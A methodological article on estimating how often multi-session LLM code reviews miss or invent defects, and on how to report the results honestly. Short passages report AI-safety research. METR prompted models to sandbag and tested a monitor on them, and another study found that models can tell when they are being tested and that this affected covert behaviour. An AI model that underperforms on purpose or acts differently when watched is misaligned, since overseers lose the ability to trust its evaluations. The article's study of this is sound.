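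The gap looks far larger in Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. The best of five models had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the typical planted bug came in a 5-line change and the typical real one in a 117-line change, often with unrelated edits. A program also created the answer key for the real bugs by marking every line the fix changed or removed, including lines that may have had nothing wrong with them. Mahmud's comparison is much fairer because it keeps the design the same. Still, real reviews do involve long, messy changes, and seeds in five-line files give little idea of how a review handles them.

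More realistic seeds can come from a project's history. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) creates bugs by learning from past fixes and reversing them, and reports that these bugs reflect real development better than ones an LLM writes on request. For the web application with `orders.ts`, the owner could find an old fix that added a missing login check and remove the check again. The unit with the seeded bug should be similar in size and complexity to the others.

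*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which used an LLM to insert vulnerabilities into existing code, warns that a sudden change in style may also reveal which bugs were planted. It assumed that the original code had no bugs, so when a model found a real one that was already there, the finding was counted as a false positive.

There may be no real examples of misconduct by AI agents to copy. METR found no natural cases of most kinds of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it told a model to produce them. Its best monitor caught 78% of the sandbagging runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

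A session might also recognise that it is taking a test and look harder than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best. This shows that models can tell when asked, but not that they notice unprompted or act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on behaviour. In one study, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while in another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers. One altered file among hundreds of real ones is probably harder to recognise as a test than a wholly artificial review, which is another reason to mix seeds into the actual review.

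### Rechecking a random sample of cleared units

Rechecking cleared units requires no artificial faults. In the 1,000-unit example, the review cleared 933 units. Suppose a person carefully examines 100 of these, chosen at random, and finds no defects. If 3% of the cleared units were defective, a sample of 100 would still contain no defects about one time in 20. So the result is consistent with a defect rate of up to about 3% among the cleared units, or about 28 missed defects.

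That limit still allows a sensitivity as low as 39%, because the review found 18 real defects and could have missed 28. After a clean sample of *n* units, meaning one with no defects, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 would lower it to 1%, or about 9 missed defects, and raise the lowest plausible sensitivity to 67%. In the example, only 2 of the 933 cleared units are defective, and a sample of 100 would include neither of them about four times in five.

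The same amount of checking is much more useful when defects are common. If half the units are defective, a sample of 100 cleared units would contain about ten missed defects.

The UK AI Security Institute says a sampling procedure of this kind would have helped improve its review of 6,390 transcripts. METR made a related estimate for MALT, based on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. It estimated that 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts it presumed harmless, or about 490, have the wrong label. METR warns of biases in which transcripts people reviewed, so this figure is less certain than one from a random sample.

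The limits above are valid only if the person who rechecks the units notices every defect. If they notice only 70%, the upper limit after a clean sample of 100 rises from 28 missed defects to about 40. Another session is a poor substitute for the person because it may overlook the same defects as the first session.

### Overlap between two reviewers

It is also possible to estimate the number of missed defects by comparing two reviewers. Suppose one finds 12 real defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If it finds half of all defects, its 10 findings imply a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. For lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ with *m* defects in common, the estimated total is

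$$N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals there are when they can't catch them all. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so those reviews could not show whether the estimates were right. Chapman's variant, which corrects for small samples, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 19.4 here.

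The method assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect that the first one missed as one that the first one found. LLM sessions often violate this assumption. If the code also contains 10 memory errors that neither session can detect, the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 20 although there are now 30 defects. This example is realistic, because none of the four review agents in *CR-Bench* (2026) caught any memory defects. Panels of LLM paper reviewers missed at least a third of the weaknesses that people raised, so they would presumably give estimates that are too low for the same reason.

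A person or a program that works differently is therefore a better second reviewer than another session. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and LLMs searching for studies relevant to a research question. Of the 316 eligible studies, 7 appeared in only one set, and in each case people had produced that set. The total of 316 leaves out any eligible study that all the original searches missed.

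Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If two sessions describe the same bug differently and the orchestrator fails to match two of the six shared defects, *m* falls to 4 and the estimated total rises to 30. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches twice. The estimate also depends on which program does the matching. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much reviews of the same paper overlap and got figures from 10.9% to 14.8% when different LLMs grouped the criticisms. Because the estimate is divided by *m*, a difference like that would change the estimated total by about a third.

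Reviewers that search in different places also raise the estimate. When darklyenergized compared the finished local system with Gemini Code Assist, only about 5% of their combined findings were on both lists, partly because the two often examined different files. If two reviewers each listed 100 defects with that much overlap, the formula would give a total of about 1,050, mostly because they search so differently. About a third of the local system's findings were false, which inflates the total further because false findings lengthen the lists without adding many matches.

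For these reasons, only confirmed findings should go into the calculation. The orchestrator must also record which session found each one before it removes duplicates. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the totals for each inspector and for both together are enough, so there is little to store. The result is best treated as a rough minimum if the reviewers are similar, and given little weight if they search for different things.

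### Whether confidence carries information in this review

A labelled sample can also show whether stated confidence separates real findings from false ones in a particular review. Suppose a review produces 600 findings, half marked "certain" and half "possible". Someone draws 40 at random from each group, removes the confidence labels, shuffles the findings and has a person judge them.

If 24 of the 40 "certain" findings are real (60%) and only 8 of the 40 "possible" findings are (20%), the stated confidence helps separate real findings from false ones. The 95% intervals are 45% to 74% and 10% to 35%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts are 12 and 10, there is no good reason to read the "certain" findings first. The same test on cleared units would show whether confident clearances are more often correct, but it needs far more labels when defects are rare.

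Sometimes a model gives every finding the same confidence label, which leaves only one group to sample from. When darklyenergized let a model mark each finding as certain or a suspicion, the model chose "certain" in all seven test cases, including three where the code was correct. METR's monitors could choose any score from 0 to 10, but most rarely used scores between the two ends.

You can also use labelled items to turn several sessions' votes into a probability. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weights each judge by how often it was right on the labelled items, then fits a curve that converts the weighted vote into a probability. On four benchmarks, using every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. Even a judge that is right 30% of the time helps, because the method can reverse its votes. Li's gain is in knowing how far to trust each answer,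 so it is consistent with Kohli's finding that weighting the judges hardly made the majority more accurate. But Li had labels for half of every benchmark, at least 175 items each time, so someone with 40 labels should expect a smaller gain.

### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose the owner wants to know how many of the 1,000 units are defective, without needing to know which ones. The sessions flagged 67, or 6.7%, and the true figure is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 that corrects for a test's known error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges:

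$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of units that the sessions would flag even if every unit were sound. The denominator is 0.85 because the sessions are only 85 percentage points more likely to flag a defective unit than a sound one.

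The answer depends heavily on the specificity when defects are rare:

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimate when 6.7% are flagged | Estimate when 47.5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | below zero | 48.8% |
| 94% | 0.8% | 49.4% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 96% | 3.1% | 50.6% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the first estimate by more than half, up or down. The same error hardly affects the estimate for the half-defective review. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one point either way, people would have to label about 1,800 sound units, more than the whole review contains.

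*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates, and a rule for dividing the labelling work between sound and defective units. In the 2% example, the rule gives a ratio of about ten sound units to every defective one, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns about the formula's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When it is barely above 0, the judge is close to guessing, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

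### Combining a few human labels with many LLM verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* is a more recent method that doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the correction formula. It works in three steps:

1. The sessions judge every unit. Here they flag 6.7%.
2. A person labels a random sample, say 200 units. The sessions flagged 13 of these (6.5%), but only 4 are defective (2%), so the sessions' rate is 4.5 points too high.
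3. Subtracting this error from the overall rate gives 6.7% − 4.5% = 2.2%.

A refinement called PPI++ calculates how much weight to give the LLM verdicts. If the verdicts are nearly useless, it uses only the human labels.

These methods help only if they give better estimates than the human labels alone. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the two running examples, assuming the sessions have judged far more units than people have labelled. It shows how many human labels each method needs to give an estimate as steady as one from 100 human labels on randomly chosen units, without LLM verdicts.

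| Method | 2% defective | 50% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Correction formula | about 340 | about 38 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 250 | about 30 |
| PPI++ | about 77 | about 28 |

When half the units are defective, using the LLM verdicts saves around two thirds of the labelling. When 2% are defective, PPI++ saves less than a quarter, and the two simpler methods do worse than ignoring the verdicts, because there are too many false findings relative to real ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a similar result on real data. When seven LLM judges predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, human labels alone gave a steadier estimate than applying the correction formula to any judge's verdicts.

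The methods also rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample. Otherwise, its estimate of the sessions' errors will reflect the sample's peculiarities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most versions also require people to choose which units to label without regard to earlier results. A reviewer who finds two defects in one directory and therefore labels more of that directory breaks this rule, though newer versions can account for this.

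The correction formula can use a labelled set that isn't a random sample, such as one in which half the units are defective, provided that the sessions make errors at the same rates on it as in the real review. Seeded defects can therefore provide the sensitivity estimate. But if they are easier to find than real ones, that estimate will be too high and the estimated number of defects too low.

### When the labels are wrong

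All these calculations rely on someone's answers being correct. Mahmud's first version of the circuit test had 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules. In six of the pairs, the "faulty" module worked exactly like the correct one and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. Those six pairs, 5% of the total, accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. They also made most models appear unable to detect bugs from one code generator. Once Mahmud removed them, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

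Wrong labels distort measured sensitivity most when defects are rare. If a person wrongly marks 1% of the 980 sound units as defective, that adds about 10 false defects to the 20 real ones. The sessions will correctly clear nearly all of the 10, but each unit they clear will count as a miss. Measured sensitivity will fall from 90% to about 62%.

It makes sense to recheck the labels wherever they disagree with the sessions, starting with the defects that every session "missed". This takes little time, but it can't find cases where the labeler and the sessions made the same mistake. A second person can roughly estimate how common those are by labeling some of the units where the first labeler and the sessions agreed.

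### When the model or the prompt changes

An error rate applies to one model with one set of instructions. Mahmud's 12 models wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. For three of the models, asking for the reason before the verdict, rather than after, raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Adding an instruction to trace the logic step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Using the old specificity after such a change would mean subtracting far too many false findings.

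The error rates can also change with the material, even when the sessions stay the same. Fiedler had LLM judges mark answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen 2.5's. Without any correction, one judge put Gemma 3 about 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected that judge's results using one set of error rates for both models, the gap grew to 33 points. The 95% interval for the corrected result ran from 19 to 49 points behind, entirely on the wrong side of zero.

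The same problem could arise when AI starts writing most of the changes to a codebase, since error rates from the older, human-written code may no longer hold. Rerunning the seeded defects and labelling a small new sample after each change of model, prompt or type of material would show whether they do. The orchestrator also has to record which model produced each verdict. Cloudflare's code-review system sometimes falls back on an older model, so it would need separate error rates for each model.

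## Deciding what people must read and how to report the result

In the 1,000-unit example, testing and rechecking reduced 67 findings to 23 for a person to examine. No person has looked at the other 44 findings or at most of the 933 cleared units. Having people read everything would cost too much, and it would help less than expected because people often miss a confident wrong verdict even when they read it.

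### How well people spot wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59, only slightly better than chance. The models' token probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations conveyed little of the information those probabilities held about which answers were doubtful.

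Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging answers about it. Participants did better when the wording matched the model's token probabilities, so that doubtful answers began with "I am not sure". Most participants were not experts, and the models are now old.

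Wrong advice misleads experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. A team that checks a review's first ten findings could become careless in the same way if all ten are correct.

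*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with 29 developers and small programs containing planted faults. Developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review that had found 42% of the faults on average. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly looked at the lines it commented on. The reviews that started from GPT-4's contained a median of 50% of the faults, the same as those written from scratch. The AI review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search.

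This casts doubt on estimates of what people and AI can find together. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 known bugs in open-source projects. The best agent caught 71.9% of them in its top five findings. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, so the researchers calculate that people and the agent would catch 82.1% between them. But this assumes that the people would have found the same bugs if they had read the agent's review first.

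Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend reading the AI review only after doing one's own. *Trusting the Tool* cites similar evidence from other fields. People follow wrong advice less often when they must decide before seeing it, and explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. So a person examining a finding should get something quick to check, such as a test and its output, rather than a longer argument. A person rechecking a cleared unit should read the code before seeing the verdict.

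Just asking people to be careful may not achieve much, since many believe they already are. In a US survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about three quarters of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

A person should check a verdict when the expected cost of leaving it unchecked is greater than the cost of the check:

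$$p \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *L* is the cost of the error if nobody catches it, and *C* is the cost of checking. The table below works this out for three verdicts, using invented error costs and a rate of $100 an hour for a person's time.

| Verdict | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
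| Severe finding | 37.6% | $5,000 | $1,880 | $200 | Yes |
| Trivial finding | 73% | $5 | $3.65 | $16 | No |
| Cleared change to login code | 9.1% | $50,000 | $4,550 | $70 | Yes |

The chance that the severe finding is false or overrated is the share of Claude Mythos Preview's high or critical findings that security researchers judged to be so. If acting on such a finding requires a $5,000 emergency release, spending two hours checking it first is clearly worthwhile.

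The trivial finding might be that a variable has a misleading name. In the 1,000-unit example, 73% of findings are false, but an unnecessary renaming does very little harm. Checking such findings wouldn't be worth the effort even if all of them were false, so the owner should accept or drop them in bulk.

The rate for the cleared change comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which had Claude models review 90 patches for the web framework Django. All had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter ones. At its default effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as in the benchmark the paper used, about 9% of the patches the model clears are wrong.

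That figure overstates the rate of $50,000 mistakes. Most wrong patches are not security flaws, and for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not require what the stricter test checks. But at these prices, the check pays for itself if *p* is above 0.14%. In the 1,000-unit example, 0.2% of cleared units are defective, so even there a person should read any cleared unit where a mistake could cost $50,000.

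This assumes that the person notices every error. If they notice only half, which was the median in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the check prevents half as much loss and *p* has to be above 0.28%. The cleared units in the 1,000-unit example would no longer qualify.

Using stated confidence for *p* can reverse the decision. If the session's output labels its severe finding "99% sure" and the owner accepts that figure, the expected loss appears to be $50, so the $200 check doesn't seem worth paying for.

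The team should measure the error rates on its own material where possible, and separately for different kinds of unit. Yang and colleagues found that agents did up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code than on open-source code. The agents also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. People were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. The researchers think agents can work without human review only on small, narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

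### The price of sessions and of people

When Anthropic's Code Review launched in March 2026, it cost $15 to $25 per pull request on average, as much as 9 to 15 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Some users quoted by InfoQ doubted that the price and the 20-minute wait would be practical for teams with many changes. Manual review is expensive too. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, it took 42 minutes on average, or $70 at the same rate, for programs of at most 528 lines.

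The AI review didn't save those developers any time. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments took 56 minutes on average. Those that started from a correct list of every planted fault took 57, because the developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code. Neither difference from the manual reviews was statistically significant.

Checking findings can cost more than producing them. The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, which is about 9.5 minutes or $16 each. At that price, checking the 7.5 findings that Anthropic's Code Review averages on large pull requests would cost about $120, several times the average price of the review. Checking code may take more or less time than checking papers, but curl's security team needed several hours to check five findings.

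The number of findings therefore matters as much as the price of the sessions. When Yang and colleagues merged five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall rose by 4.7 points and cost rose to 5.5 times the original. Asking a single session for a more comprehensive list raised recall by 5.3 points and cost slightly less than the original. However, the average list grew from about 3.1 findings to 4.6. Having a person check them all would cost around $24 more per change, while the session itself cost less than $2.

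### Letting a model decide most cases

An *escalation rule* saves human time by letting a model decide the cases it is likely to get right and sending the rest to a stronger model or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a rule with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the owner wants the model's decisions to match people's at least 90% of the time:

1. People label a few hundred cases.
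2. The model judges the same cases and gets a confidence score for each.
3. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how often the model disagreed with people on cases above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. It stops before that limit goes above 10%.
5. From then on, the model decides only cases above the threshold. A stronger model with its own threshold takes the rest, and people can take whatever no model is confident enough to decide.

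For example, suppose 200 of 500 labelled cases score above 0.9, and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%). The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the program tests a threshold of 0.8. 300 cases score above 0.8, with 24 disagreements (8%). The upper limit is now just over 10%, so the threshold stays at 0.9 and the model decides about 40% of cases.

The guarantee is that, among the cases the models decide, they will agree with people at least as often as the target requires. The chance that an unlucky set of labels breaks this guarantee is at most 10%, or another level the owner chooses. In a test on chatbot answers with a target of 85%, the models decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of trials. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed agreement, without the upper limit,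 met the target in only 54% of trials.

Stated confidence was a poor score, with an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4 on one dataset. Jung and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.72 by instead showing the model examples of different people's past judgements, one person at a time, and measuring how much the resulting verdicts agreed. A poor score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it means the model can decide fewer cases.

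The labelled cases have to be a random sample of the kind of material the model will judge. The experiments used 392 to 500 of them. The guarantee held in a test where the labelled answers and the new ones came from different chatbots, but the proof doesn't cover such differences.

When defects are rare, a target for overall agreement is nearly worthless, because a model could meet it by clearing every unit. The owner should set a separate target for clearances, which takes many more labels. To show that at most 1% of clearances are wrong, at the same 10% risk, people would have to label at least 230 cleared units and find no errors.

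The guarantee is also about agreement with people, who can be wrong or inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### When every session agrees on the wrong verdict

An orchestrator that has no labelled cases and calls in a person only when sessions disagree will miss any error the sessions share. In one test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a function estimated interest rates between known points along a straight line, although the field's convention is a log-linear curve. All five AI reviews raised a different point, about whether the inputs were sorted, and declared the code correct. The convention was nowhere in the code, so more reviews would probably have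 reached the same verdict.

Rerunning one model can be just as uninformative. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews at high effort, and no verdict changed. At that setting the model accepted 45% of the wrong patches, so it was repeating its mistakes. The sample is small, but a rule that sent reviews to a person only when the verdict changed would have sent none of these.

Labelled cases give some protection against errors that the sessions share. If such an error occurs in the labelled sample, it counts as a disagreement with people and raises the threshold. The rule can't account for kinds of error that are missing from the labelled sample, so it makes sense to also send people a small random sample of unanimous verdicts and every unit in a critical place, whether or not the sessions agree about it.

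### What an honest report states

The final report should let a reader see what the sessions read, what became of each finding, how often the review is wrong and which models took part. For the 1,000-unit example, a summary might read:

> Sessions running on one model reviewed 1,000 units. According to the tool logs, they read 940 in full and parts of the other 60. They reported 67 findings. A person examined 23 of these, confirmed 17 and refuted 6. The other 44 are unresolved. The tests did not reproduce them and a second session did not support them, but no person has examined them. The review caught 18 of 20 planted defects (90%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97%). A person rechecked 100 cleared units and found no defects, so up to 3% of the cleared units could still be defective.

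The full report would name the model and its version, list the partly read units, and include the 44 unresolved findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) points out that measuring only what a review catches hides what it drops. The report should also name any model that wrote the material, so that readers can take into account whether a model reviewed its own work. One user quoted by InfoQ objected that Claude was reviewing code that Claude had written.

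Anyone who reports a finding as "confirmed" should always state who confirmed it and how. In the curl report, "confirmed" meant only that the model had looked at the code again.

Kwon found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code review but still declined to state that the error rate was under 1%. The usual formula gives an upper limit of about 2%, and even that limit assumes that the claims are independent and that someone has fully settled whether each one is correct. The claims came from only eight cases, and Kwon didn't think either assumption held.

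Shen and colleagues are similarly open about their study. They list 19 departures from their plans, including a bug in their label check that wrongly excluded three patches. They later had the models review those patches, and they report that including them changes none of the main conclusions. They also give the total spent on model use ($50.69) and state that no person validated the AI-generated analysis of why the models had rejected each patch. Reporting these details makes the results look less tidy, but it helps readers judge which ones to rely on.

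### One finding, written badly and well

A merged report might describe the problem in `orders.ts` like this:

> CRITICAL: Severe authentication bypass in `orders.ts` allows attackers to delete arbitrary orders. Confirmed by our multi-agent review with 98% confidence. Immediate action required.

This may well be true, but a developer can't tell where to look, what "confirmed" means or where the 98% came from. A better version would be:

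> Line 88 of `orders.ts` (version 4f2a91c) lets someone who isn't logged in delete an order. In a test on a clean copy of the application with logins switched on, a request without a login deleted order 17. With a login check added, the application refused the same request, and a logged-in user could still delete the order. The test and its output are attached. A developer repeated the test and got the same result. One of three sessions, all running on the same model, reported the bug. The other two cleared the file on the assumption that the router checks for a login, which it doesn't do for this request. Nobody has checked whether orders can also be deleted in bulk without a login. The session that reported the bug rated it critical, and no person has reviewed that rating.

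The second version is much longer because it gives the developer a test to run and states what nobody has checked yet. Longer explanations tend to make people more trusting, but these additions help the developer check the result.
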